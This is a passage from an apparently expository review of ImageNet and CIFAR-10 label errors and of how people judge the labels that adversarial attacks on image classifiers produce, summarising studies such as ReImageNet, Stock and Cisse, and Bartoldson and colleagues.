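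About 12 percent of the gold labels are incorrect. This includes the 3.8 percent of images that show nothing from any ImageNet class, so in about 8 percent of all images the gold label is wrong and another class is right. A third of the images (16,666, or 33.3 percent) are multi-label, meaning they have more than one correct label. The gold label is one of the correct labels for 92 percent of these. About half of the multi-label images have exactly two correct labels, and 970 have six or more.

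These numbers limit scores that rely on gold labels. A classifier that always named something present in the image would still be marked wrong on about 12 percent of the images, even without an adversarial attack. On another 31 percent, it could lose points by naming a correct class other than the gold label.

Classifiers trained on ImageNet lose few points this way. On the images that have a valid class, EVA-02, the strongest of these classifiers that Volkov and colleagues tested, scored 91.33 percent with the gold labels and 91.38 percent with the new ones. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model not built around ImageNet's labels, rose from 72.5 to 77.6 percent. Networks trained on ImageNet have probably learned to guess the recorded label even when it is wrong, a habit Beyer and colleagues had noticed, so they gain about as much from additional correct answers as they lose when wrong gold labels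 are removed.

ReImageNet's labels have their own weaknesses. The annotators were not specialists in most animal groups, all had a European background, and the suggestions may have influenced them. A second round of checks was still under way when Volkov and colleagues published the figures, though they expect only small changes.

### Why the multi-label rate runs from 11 to 33 percent

The four studies looked at photographs from the same validation set but asked different questions about them.

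| Study | Who judged | Images that people reviewed | Question | Multi-label images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beyer and colleagues | Five crowd workers per image | 24,889 | Which of these proposed classes are present? | 14.9% of all 50,000 |
| Shankar and colleagues | Three of the researchers | 20,000 | Is this network's prediction correct? | 18.2% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Five crowd workers per image | 5,440 | Gold label, suggested label, both or neither? | 11.0% of the flagged images |
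| Volkov and colleagues | Seven trained annotators | 50,000 | Which objects stand out at first sight? | 33.3% |

The lowest figure is 597 out of the 5,440 flagged images, not a rate for ImageNet, and the question allowed for only one class besides the gold label. ReaL reaches 14.9 percent by counting every unreviewed image as having one label. Among the images that people reviewed, about 30 percent had several.

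People also find more objects when they look harder. After the human test, Shankar and colleagues reviewed the 2,000 images again and added labels to 531 of them. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object. Annotators zoomed in and found T-shirts and car wheels a few dozen pixels wide, which they could recognize only from context, and the labels came to depend on how patient each annotator was. The team then asked only for what a viewer notices immediately, but attributes its high rate partly to having first asked for every object.

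The number of labels an image gets also depends on what counts as a separate label. ReImageNet adds broader classes automatically, so every agaric is also labeled "mushroom", and it labels materials, so a woolen cardigan is both "cardigan" and "wool". It counts near-synonyms as one label, though it accepts either name when scoring a classifier, whereas ReaL counts "laptop" and "notebook" as two.

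There is therefore no single true multi-label rate. The share of wrong gold labels varies less. It was 10 percent among the images that kept a label in ReaL, about 9 percent in the expert review in Northcutt's study, and 12 percent in ReImageNet. Studies with similar totals can still disagree about individual images. In 2024, Kisel and colleagues compared the revisions made before ReImageNet and found that 57 percent of the validation images had been checked in more than one study. The studies gave identical labels to only 33 percent of the validation set, or fewer than three in five of the images they shared. The comparison was strict, since it accepted the Mechanical Turk answers only if all five workers agreed.

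### Label errors in test sets built to make classifiers fail

Several other test sets use ImageNet's classes with new pictures. ImageNet-A, the most relevant to adversarial examples, contains 7,500 unmodified photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

Selecting pictures in this way also favors wrong labels. Suppose that 5 percent of a large pool of photographs are mislabeled and that a classifier correctly names 90 percent of the others. If the makers keep only the pictures on which the classifier contradicts the label, they keep nearly all the mislabeled ones and a tenth of the rest. About a third of the resulting collection is then mislabeled, unless somebody checks it. Any list of a good classifier's failures tends to overrepresent wrong labels in this way. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed the remaining mistakes of a few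 top networks on ImageNet images with multiple accepted labels, where the best networks score above 97 percent. They found that nearly half of the supposed mistakes were not mistakes, but that about 40 percent were obvious errors to the human reviewers.

Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in ImageNet-A without relabeling it. They took two strong models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, and looked only at images on which both gave the same answer. On ImageNet, in the classes that ImageNet-A uses, the shared answer was outside ReImageNet's accepted label set for 2.57 percent of such images. On ImageNet-A, the shared answer contradicted the given label for 14.80 percent of 3,541 images. The difference gives the estimated number of mislabeled images:

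(0.1480 − 0.0257) × 3,541 ≈ 433

The calculation assumes that when the two models agree, they are wrong at the same rate on both datasets. If so, wrong labels must account for the excess. Volkov and colleagues call the result a lower bound, and it does leave out the 3,959 images on which the models disagree.

However, the assumption is weakest for ImageNet-A, which was built from pictures that mislead classifiers, and such a picture may well mislead two models in the same way. If the models' shared answers were wrong 8 percent of the time on ImageNet-A, the estimate would fall to about 240. ImageNet-A also gives each image only one label, so the models' answer may differ from it by naming another object in the picture. Some of the 433 could therefore be incomplete labels rather than wrong ones.

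The same comparison supports most of the labels it tests. On about 3,000 images from ImageNet-A, both models independently produced the given label, so the classifiers that failed on those images very probably made real errors.

Other derived sets show smaller gaps. On ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, shared answers contradicted the label for 13.4 percent of images, compared with 4.7 percent for the same classes in ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions, the figures were 5.0 and 3.0 percent.

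### AI models as annotators

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can help correct wrong labels as well as find them. They used an earlier, partial version of ReImageNet that covered 625 classes, and selected the 2,972 images for which their trained annotators had rejected the gold label. They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to list every ImageNet class in each image. For about half of these images, GPT-4o gave valid labels that differed from the annotators' own.

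Annotators then reviewed the images again, seeing GPT-4o's answer, the earlier human labels, the gold label and another network's answer in random order and without their sources. Among the disputed images, they replaced the earlier labels with GPT-4o's answer or added it to them for 53 percent of those with one label and 50 percent of those with several. They kept at least some of the earlier human labels and added nothing from GPT-4o for 31 and 48 percent, respectively.

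On disputed images with a single label, annotators taking a second look completely discarded the earlier human label in about half the cases. The annotators' first corrections were clearly unreliable on these images. But the images were unusually hard, so the model would not correct trained people that often on ordinary photographs. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models label images better together than alone, and that a language model without human help outperforms untrained crowd workers.

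That conclusion does not apply to attacked images. A perturbation designed to fool one network often fools others, so a model's label for an attacked image could be wrong for the same reason as the classifier's. Models can still propose classes for people to judge.

### From accepted label sets to attacks

An accepted label set records which classes are correct, but not how many people would choose each one. Beyer and colleagues published their workers' individual answers, but these do not form a soft label because the workers judged each proposed class separately. All five workers could say "yes" to both "computer keyboard" and "coffee mug". A label set can also fail to distinguish a picture that shows two things from one that could show either of two things. Shankar and colleagues accept both "lakeshore" and "seashore" for an unclear shore, just as they accept both "desk" and "monitor"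 for a picture of an office.

A class can also be missing from the set because nobody considered it. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, human participants gave answers that none of the 72 networks had predicted, so the team had to review those answers before scoring them. An attacked classifier can likewise output a class that no network proposed for the original photograph. ReaL accuracy would count that output as wrong even though no person had judged it.

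None of these researchers attacked the images. A multi-label rate of 33.3 percent means that an attack could end at another correct class on that share of photographs, but the share on which one does may be far lower. If attacks moved the output to a random new class, they would hit the second correct label of a two-label image about once in a thousand attempts. But an attack that can end at any new class tends to reach one to which the classifier already assigned a fairly high probability, and Beyer and colleagues found that networks' second and third predictions are in the accepted label set far more often than expected by chance. To find out how often attacks end at a correct class, people would have to review the outputs on attacked images.

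## Attacks that lead to a label people also accept

In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) attacked ImageNet photographs and asked people whether the class the network then predicted was relevant to the picture. People accepted about a fifth of these predictions.

### Asking people about the network's new answer

Stock and Cisse attacked ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50. They used correctly classified validation images from 20 classes. The attack took up to ten steps, each changing the pixel values by 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, none changed by more than 0.01, or about 2.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack was untargeted, meaning it could end at any class except the gold label.

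Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each attacked image with the predicted class and said whether the class was relevant for the image. Stock and Cisse counted the prediction as correct if at least four of the five said it was.

The attack lowered the network's accuracy from 77.31 to 7.96 percent, which is an error of 92.04 percent. The workers accepted 22.01 percent of the predictions on attacked images, and this reduced the error to 76.78 percent. The reduction is smaller than 22 points because the acceptance rate applies only to the accuracy that the attack removed:

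77.31 − 7.96 = 69.35

0.2201 × 69.35 = 15.26

92.04 − 15.26 = 76.78

The network had misclassified the other 22.69 percent of images before any attack. These images still count as errors in the total, although people might have accepted some of those predictions too.

Stock and Cisse asked workers the same question about every unmodified validation image that ResNet-101 got wrong. Counting the accepted answers as correct lowered the network's error from 22.69 to 9.47 percent. Workers accepted 58 percent of these ordinary errors, compared with 22 percent of the errors that the attack produced. An attack evidently produces indefensible answers much more often than the network does by itself.

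A consistent calculation would correct both groups of images. If the attacker left the accepted ordinary errors alone, the error under attack would fall by another 13.22 points, to about 64 percent. If the attacker attacked those images too, with the same rates of success and acceptance as on the others, the error would be about 73 percent. The corrected error without an attack is 9.47 percent, so on either assumption most of the increase in error from the attack remains after people have reviewed the labels.

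The exact figures are less reliable than this conclusion. The 20 classes contain only 1,000 validation images, and the acceptance rate must depend on which classes they are. The starting accuracy of 77.31 percent is also exactly ResNet-101's accuracy on all 1,000 classes, so the corrected error may combine an acceptance rate from 20 classes with accuracies from the whole validation set.

### What a "yes" is worth

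Someone who hears a suggestion and has to say yes or no may agree out of politeness, haste or a wish to find something that fits. The four-out-of-five rule gives good protection against this kind of agreement if the workers err independently. If each worker says yes to an unsuitable label with probability q, the label passes with probability

5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

At q = 0.3, this is only 3 percent. Careless agreement alone would produce a 22 percent acceptance rate only if workers said yes to more than half of all unsuitable labels.

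The rule gives much less protection when all five workers have the same reason to say yes. Few people can tell a Gordon setter from other black and tan dogs, so a whole panel may accept the wrong breed. "Relevant" is also a weaker standard than "correct". In one of Stock and Cisse's examples, the attack changed the network's answer from "jeep" to "ambulance". The picture shows a red cross, which makes "ambulance" relevant, but a viewer might want more evidence before deciding whether the vehicle is an ambulance.

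Results on unmodified images suggest that Stock and Cisse's question was indeed lenient. Beyer and colleagues required workers to be 95 percent sure and removed only a little over a quarter of ResNet-50's errors, about half the share that Stock and Cisse's question removed for ResNet-101. The networks and images differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the gap. If the stricter question also halved the acceptance rate on attacked images, that rate would be about 11 percent.

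Stock and Cisse did not also show workers attacked images with random labels, so their results can't tell us how readily the workers would have agreed with any label. *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, by Zhou and Firestone, did include random labels. In one of its experiments, 200 people saw natural photographs with a small adversarial patch in one corner and chose between the machine's label and a random one. They chose the machine's label 73 percent of the time, according to a later calculation by Dujmović and colleagues, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. This doesn't measure whether people accepted the label, because someone who saw only a daisy still had to pick one of two wrong labels. The patches also sometimes looked like tiny pictures of the target class.

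Random labels are also too easy a comparison. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues showed people images that look like abstract patterns but that a network confidently assigns to a class. People chose the network's label 49.8 percent of the time when the other three options were random. They chose it only 28.5 percent of the time, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, when the other options shared visible features with the pattern, such as an orange curve. A full test of attacked photographs would therefore need random labels to measure careless agreement and labels of similar-looking classes to measure how finely people distinguish between classes.

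Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) ran the closest parallel to Stock and Cisse's test. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, they showed people 150 attacked ImageNet images, mixed with ordinary ones, and asked whether the network's label was right. The network was ResNet-34, and the attack was stronger than Stock and Cisse's, with a budget of 16/255. Before each question, participants read a definition of the predicted class and saw three typical photographs of it, which should have helped them reject wrong labels. The most accurate group still accepted about 25 percent of the labels on attacked images. This is similar to Stock and Cisse's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of individual answers and the other is a share of images whose label four out of five people accepted.

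When a person agrees with the label of an attacked image, Nguyen and colleagues count this as a human mistake, while Stock and Cisse count it as a correct prediction by the network. Both interpretations are probably right for some of the images. Neither study asked people to point to the object whose label they had accepted.

Stock and Cisse also did not show people the unmodified photographs with the labels that the attack produced, so their 22 percent includes any labels that became acceptable only because the attack changed the picture. Such cases should be rare when the changes are as small as theirs, but they are more of a concern when an attack can make larger changes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives an example in which both people and the model called an attacked picture of a house a road.

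### Showing only the regions behind the prediction

In a second version of the test, workers saw only the eight patches of the attacked image that had contributed most to the prediction. Stock and Cisse found these patches with LIME, which divides a picture into patches, hides random combinations of them and records how the network's output changes. It estimates from about a thousand such trials how much each patch supports the predicted class. Acceptance rose from 22.01 to 30.80 percent. Applying the higher rate to the same 69.35 points gives an error of 70.68 percent.

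Stock and Cisse looked at the images that people accepted only in this version and found two reasons. Sometimes the patches drew attention to an object that viewers of the whole image had missed, such as a tripod. In other cases, hiding the surroundings made a wrong label plausible, such as "torch" or "honeycomb". They conclude that explanations reduce the effect of the attack in both cases. That is reasonable for the tripod, which is in the image. But for the torch, the patches hid the information that would have exposed the error, and the network's label was still wrong.

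Other experiments show that explanations can lead people to accept a prediction without helping them judge whether it is right. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, showed people heatmaps of the image regions behind a prediction but withheld the name of the class. With GradCAM, a common heatmap method, participants believed 70.8 percent of the correct ImageNet predictions and 55.2 percent of the wrong ones. With BagNet, a network designed to be easy to explain, they believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones (64.4 and 66.0 percent). Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations tended to make people accept wrong breeds on attacked pictures of dogs. Across all their attacked ImageNet pictures, however, heatmaps did no harm, and showing the three most similar training images of the predicted class helped people reject about four percentage points more of the wrong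 labels.

The extra 9 points in Stock and Cisse's second test therefore mix overlooked objects and persuasion in unknown proportions. Showing people the whole picture again after the patches would separate the two, because viewers who have found the tripod will still see it, while those who saw the torch should no longer see it. Until someone does this, 22 percent is the better figure for how often the attacked image supports the new label.

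### The classes that attacked images fall into

Researchers can check, without asking people, whether the fooled network had already ranked the new class highly for the unmodified image. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, did this for 289,244 attacked images that had fooled a network other than the one used to create them. The new class had been among the fooled network's five most probable classes for the unmodified image in 71.1 percent of cases, and among the top three in 59.6 percent. A class drawn at random would be ranked second to fifth only 0.4 percent of the time.

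The new class was also often close in meaning to the original. The researchers used WordNet's hierarchy to count how often both belonged to the same group of related classes. A random class is more likely to belong to a large group than a small one, so the last column of the table gives the share expected if attacks led to random classes.

| Group | Classes in the group | Stayed in the group | Expected at random |
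| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Cats and other felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Motor vehicles | 22 | 47.2% | 2.1% |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% |
| Edible fruit | 10 | 23.0% | 0.9% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4% | 0.3% |

Ozbulak and colleagues call many of these results plausible misclassifications rather than adversarial successes. That goes too far when judging whether a label is correct. A network that labels a husky a malamute makes a smaller error than one that labels it a fire truck, but both labels are wrong.

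Attacks on photographs of manufactured objects led to a label in the top five almost as often as attacks on photographs of living things (70.2 percent, compared with 72.8 percent), but the label seldom stayed within a small group of related classes. One probable reason is that a runner-up label for a picture of an office names another object on the desk. Such a label can be correct even though it is far from the gold label in WordNet. Judging labels by closeness in meaning is therefore a poor substitute for human review, since it accepts wrong breeds and rejects correct labels for other objects in the picture.

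The 71 percent also comes from unusual attacks. The images were made for an earlier study by the same team. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) aimed each attack at a randomly chosen class on one network and checked after every step whether any of six other networks had changed its prediction. Those networks usually switched to a class they had already rated as probable rather than to the attack's target. The perturbation limit was large, at 38/255, and ordinary noise or a contrast change within that limit made at least one network misclassify about half of the photographs. Much of the pattern may therefore show what happens when a network loses confidence, rather than which class an attacker with direct access to the network would make it predict.

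### Aiming the attack at a chosen class

To avoid disputes over similar dog breeds, a researcher can choose in advance which wrong class the attack should produce. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) recommends such a targeted attack for ImageNet, because untargeted ones can produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as one sled dog breed for another. The attack targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the clean image. For a photograph of a dog, this might be "airplane", a label that hardly anyone would accept.

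Undefended networks fail this test too. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks, and two different attacks made them predict the least probable class close to 100 percent of the time. For such networks, the fifth of predictions that Stock and Cisse's workers accepted shows only where an untargeted attack happened to stop. An attacker could have forced an indefensible label instead, usually by changing the image somewhat more.

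The choice of target matters a great deal for networks that resist attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of target: a wrong class drawn at random, the easiest wrong class to reach, and the hardest. Suppose that, within some budget, an attacker can change a defended network's answer for a picture of an ambulance to "school bus" but not to "goldfish". Everyone would agree that "school bus" is wrong, yet the network would appear robust if the attack aimed only at "goldfish". Aiming at the easiest target would expose the failure, but it would also bring back synonyms of the correct label and labels for other objects in the picture, which targeting was meant to exclude.

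Considering only targeted attacks also misses much of the danger from attackers who lack access to the network and must prepare their images on another one. Ozbulak and colleagues note that such images cause some other error far more often than they reach their intended class. Many attackers don't need a particular wrong answer, such as the pirate with the boxing match, who needs the filter to output anything except "boxing match".

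Broader classes offer a compromise, because the attacker can still choose among many wrong answers but gets no credit for confusing close relatives. Muthukumar and colleagues propose a graded version, in which confusing an English foxhound with a fire truck lowers robust accuracy more than confusing it with an Irish wolfhound. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested broader classes on three versions of the image-text network CLIP that earlier researchers had tuned to resist attacks. The attacks tried to make the networks get the parent class wrong, such as "equine" for a horse or "bag" for a backpack. All three networks were fragile at this level, so confusion between close relatives cannot account for all of their failures. Part of the weakness may come from the tuning, which had used only the narrow classes. Broader classes also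 don't help with the cluttered desk, where the correct answers have different parent classes.

### Newer networks

The studies by Stock and Cisse and by Ozbulak and colleagues both used networks from before 2022, and nobody seems to have repeated the yes-or-no test on models from 2025 or 2026. The old acceptance rates may not apply to newer models. When Stock and Cisse showed workers the ordinary errors of four networks, the workers accepted 43 percent of those made by ResNet-18, the least accurate, and 58 percent of those made by ResNet-101, the most accurate. Acceptance might also rise with accuracy under attack, particularly for defended networks, which an attacker can push only to nearby labels.

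The closest recent experiment used generated images instead of attacked photographs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks. They used an image generator to find 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks disagreed, with one favoring "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Ten people judged each picture by choosing one of the two classes. Each network matched their choices only about half the time (48.6 to 51.3 percent).

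That result is less bad than it sounds, because the two networks always gave opposite answers. Every human choice therefore agreed with exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks had to be 50 percent. The experiment could have shown that one network was closer to people than the rest, but it did not.

People's agreement with each other is more informative. A participant's choice matched the majority of the other nine about 86 percent of the time, so most of these pictures were not ambiguous between the two classes, and on each of those one of the networks was clearly wrong. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other defended networks that had not been used to create the pictures and could have agreed with people on all of them. These networks matched an individual participant's choice 67.3 percent of the time on average, while two participants matched each other 81.3 percent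 of the time.

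## Attacks that change what people see

Stock and Cisse attacked an undefended network with changes so small that people saw almost the same picture before and after. But some of the perturbations that fool networks trained on attacked images also change what people see. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens on CIFAR-10 by asking people to label the attacked images that had fooled their best network. For more than a quarter of those images, people could no longer reliably recognize the recorded class.

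### A human check of the CIFAR-10 benchmark

The network had learned mostly from synthetic images, which an attack modified during training. It classified 93.68 percent of the clean test images correctly. The researchers then ran AutoAttack, a standard program that combines four attacks, with changes limited to 8/255 per pixel. Robust accuracy was 73.71 percent, a record in 2024, so the network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 images.

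Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, classified the attacked versions of these 2,629 images. Each judge chose one of the ten classes and gave a confidence of low or high. The three people worked at home or in the office over several days. A web page showed them each attacked image first and the clean version after they had answered, so each person classified 5,258 images in all.

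An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges chose the gold label, or if one judge chose it with high confidence. A single hesitant answer was not enough, because people often guessed correctly when they were unsure. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

For 39 percent of the invalid images, or about 284, the network and a majority of the people gave the same wrong answer. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive. One attacked horse looks like a dog, and other perturbations added features of birds or deer. The network's output on a deceptive image is an error only under the carried-label definition, because most people now see the class that the network predicts. The remaining invalid images, about 443, show no clear object.

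The researchers then removed the invalid images and scored the network again. They also estimated people's accuracy on the whole test set. They assumed that people would be right on all 7,371 images that the network got right, and added the average number of correct human answers on the rest.

| Test images | Number | Network correct | People correct (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
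| Without the invalid ones | 9,273 | 79.49% | 96.46% |

Both scores rise by about six points, so the gap between the network and people stays at about 17 points, and the invalid images explain almost none of it. After the cleaning, 1,902 of the 2,629 failures (72 percent) remain. Comparing the network with a perfect score would still overestimate how much the network must improve to match people, since they don't reach 100 percent on these images either.

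### Doubt that existed before the attack

The validity rule uses only the answers about attacked images. The 727 invalid images therefore mix ambiguity caused by the attack with ambiguity before the attack. The judges' answers about the clean versions help to separate the two, at least in total. The estimate of 90.46 percent implies that the average person was right on 1,675 of the attacked images:

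9,046 − 7,371 = 1,675

1,675 / 2,629 ≈ 63.7%

Bartoldson and colleagues write that people's accuracy on the attacked images, 64 percent, was 25 percent lower than on the clean versions. Accuracy on the clean images was about 89 percent if they mean percentage points, or about 85 percent if they mean a quarter lower. People thus mislabeled between 11 and 15 percent of these images before the attack, two to three times the 5 percent error rate in CIFAR-10H, and 36 percent after it.

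The attack raised people's estimated error rate across the whole test set from 3–4% to 9.5%.

The network also misclassified the clean versions of 632 of these images, nearly a quarter of the 2,629, and each of those errors counts as a failure under attack too. An attacker does not need to modify an image that the network already gets wrong. If AutoAttack left these 632 unchanged, the entire drop in human accuracy came from the other 1,997 images, and a 25-point drop across all 2,629 would mean a drop of about 33 points on those 1,997.

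Label errors, rather than the attack, may also explain why some images are classed as deceptive. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed label errors in 0.54 percent of the CIFAR-10 test set, which is 54 images. If the dataset records "cat" for a clear picture of a frog, people and a good network will both answer "frog", with or without a perturbation, so the rule would class the picture as deceptive. If all 54 images were classed this way, they would make up about a fifth of the deceptive group.

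Applying the validity rule to the clean versions as well would show which images the perturbation had made invalid, because those images would pass when clean and fail when attacked. The three people had already given the answers needed for this comparison, but the count of 727 was made without them.

### How well the estimates hold up

The count of 727 doubtful images is probably too low, because the rule is lenient. For example, 27 of 50 people call the attacked tabby "cat" and 23 call it "dog". If four judges answer in those proportions, there is about a three in four chance that at least two will say "cat" and the image will pass as valid. A single confident "cat" would also be enough. GPT-4's vote could only help an image pass, so a panel without it would have found at least as many invalid images.

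The choice of judges creates more uncertainty. All three people belonged to the research group and knew that every attacked image had fooled the network. The web page also showed them their running scores. They may have looked for tricks that an ordinary viewer would not suspect, although their familiarity with CIFAR-10 should have helped them find the right class. Each person's accuracy fell by at least 21 percent from the clean images to the attacked ones, so the drop does not depend on one careless judge, but three colleagues are too few to represent people in general.

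The study also had no control images with random noise of the same strength, so some of the drop could come from worse picture quality rather than from the direction of the attack. This is less likely for the deceptive images, where people's labels matched the network's wrong class.

Nobody checked the assumption that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly. The CIFAR-10H participants made mistakes on easy images too. An error rate of 3 percent on those images would lower the estimate of human accuracy from 90.5 to about 88 percent.

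All of the attacked images were also designed to fool one particular network. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that their human scores therefore do not measure how well people would do against an attack designed to fool people. The cleaned test set also does not transfer easily to other networks, because AutoAttack produces new perturbations for each one. An image that became unrecognizable here might stay clear when AutoAttack targets a different network. The judges saw only the images this network got wrong, so removing images could only raise its score. Some of the 7,371 images counted as correct may also no longer show their original class, in which case the network got credit for giving an outdated label.

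A second line of evidence appears to confirm a limit near 90 percent. In more than 200 training runs, the researchers varied the size of the network and the number and quality of the training images. They then fitted a curve to the resulting loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. For perfect synthetic images, the curve is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of adjustable values in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow without limit, only E remains. One version of the fit puts E at 0.48 and another at 0.52. To turn loss into accuracy under attack, the researchers used a straight line:

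accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

The two values of E give limits of 89.8 and 86.8 percent. Only the first is very close to the human estimate of 90.46 percent. Both limits lie far beyond the data, since the best network reached only 74 percent. The curve also describes only one family of networks trained in one way, and it could level off for reasons unrelated to invalid images. The close match may therefore be a coincidence, especially since a slightly different assumption would shift the human estimate by two points.

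### Why attacks on robust networks affect people more

The perturbation budget is 8/255 for both robust and ordinary networks, so the size of the perturbation cannot explain the difference. An ordinary network reacts to faint patterns that mean nothing to people, and an attacker can exploit them with a small perturbation. A network trained on attacked images learns to keep its answer when such patterns appear, so it has to rely more on features that a small perturbation cannot easily add or erase, such as outlines and body parts. People rely on these features too, so an attacker who wants to move a robust network from "horse" to "dog" has to make the picture look more like a dog.

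Gaziv and colleagues' experiments support this explanation, because changes of equal size had much effect on people only when the researchers used robust networks to design them. Those changes were well above 8/255, however. The smaller budget limits how much an attacker can alter the picture, even with a robust network, and within it Bartoldson's team found a clear wrong class in only about 3 percent of the test set.

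Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, give a more formal account. They treat a targeted attack as a random draw from the product of two probability distributions:

p(attacked image) ∝ p_victim × p_distance

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The term p_distance is high for images close to the original, and p_victim is high for images that the network assigns to the target class. For a robust network, p_victim is high mainly for images that look like the target class to people. Few such images are close to a photograph of something else, so the two distributions barely overlap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack on a single image typically can't fool the network without losing the image's original meaning.

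This argument concerns attacks without a pixel limit, and it describes a tendency with many exceptions. On CIFAR-10, 1,902 attacked images fooled a robust network and still passed the validity rule. But the same reasoning affects how Zhang and colleagues select their own images. When several candidates fool the network equally well, their cautious option keeps the one with the lowest predicted probability for the target class, because they expect the others to have strayed further from the original.

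Attacking many networks at once may have a similar effect, because the perturbation must use features that all of them share. Elsayed and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a cat that already looked a little like a dog. A perturbation designed to fool ten networks made it look much more like a dog than one designed to fool fewer networks did. This is a single picture, which they chose because it was close to the boundary between cat and dog, but it suggests that attacks can more easily add ambiguity to images that are already ambiguous.

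The attacks used in training can also change an image's apparent class. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that could be a horse or a dog after the weaker attack used to train their network, but training still treats "horse" as the only correct answer. They call this finding preliminary and do not estimate how many training images it affects.

### Brief viewing and guessing the machine's answer

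Earlier experiments on whether adversarial images fool people mostly measured weaker effects than a lasting change of label. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, each followed by a rapid series of random patterns to interrupt visual processing. Participants pressed one of two buttons, such as "dog" or "cat". The perturbations changed pixel values by 32 out of 255, enough for people to notice. The attack targeted ten networks, each with an extra input layer that imitated how human vision blurs away from the center of gaze.

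To check whether the perturbations merely degraded the pictures, the researchers also added them upside down, which preserves their strength but breaks their alignment with the picture. Most participants were less accurate when the perturbation was upright than when it was upside down: 22 of 35 for dogs and cats, 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage, and 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes. In another condition, neither answer offered was correct. For example, participants saw an airplane perturbed toward "dog" and had to choose between "dog" and "cat". They picked the targeted class more often than chance in all three pairs.

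The direction of the perturbation therefore influenced people's answers, but it did not make the gold label wrong. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that they fooled people rather than changed the true class, because viewers with unlimited time generally still see the original class. In the CIFAR-10 study, however, people had unlimited time and still gave wrong answers. These answers are harder to call human error, because no better judge is available to say what the altered picture shows.

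Wichmann and Geirhos add that people often make mistakes anyway when images appear so briefly. Even on clean images, participants were right only about 75 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. The two classes were also always related, so the experiment did not test whether people would confuse unrelated things, such as a banana and a crocodile. These choices make a small effect easier to detect but provide little evidence about normal viewing. Veerabadran and colleagues later found an effect without a time limit, but it was a slight preference between two nearly identical pictures, which is also much weaker than a change in the label people give an image.

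In one of the eight experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone showed people 100 handwritten digits that an attack had altered and asked them to guess how the machine had classified each one. Participants had to disregard the digit they saw first, and 89 percent of them guessed the machine's answer more often than chance. The experiment supports the gold labels because the task assumes that people still recognize the original digit.

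Another experiment asked participants "What is this?" and offered 48 labels. Ninety percent of them chose the machine's label more often than chance, which is a low bar when guessing succeeds about once in 48 tries. The images were abstract patterns that had never shown an object, so there was no original label for the attack to change. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between a pattern that looks like a bagel and one that appears to be a bagel. Dujmović and colleagues later showed that such agreement depends strongly on the alternatives people can choose from.

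### Unrestricted attacks

Attacks without a pixel limit depend on human review, but Fazlija and colleagues found that many papers on them used only automated scores or did not evaluate image quality at all. In their study, SCOOTER, 346 people judged images from six such attacks.

The attacks started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that each showed exactly one ImageNet class, according to ReaL's labels. This excluded photographs showing several classes, such as those of cluttered desks. The target was a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of up to 4/255, and it had classified all of the originals correctly. Each participant rated 50 unmodified photographs and 50 images produced by one attack on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

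| Attack | What it does | Fooled the network | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, unmodified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemanticAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Recolors selected regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolors regions with colors typical of real scenes | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Alters the image inside an image generator | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
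| AdvPP | Generates a variant close to the original | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Generates a new image loosely based on the original | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

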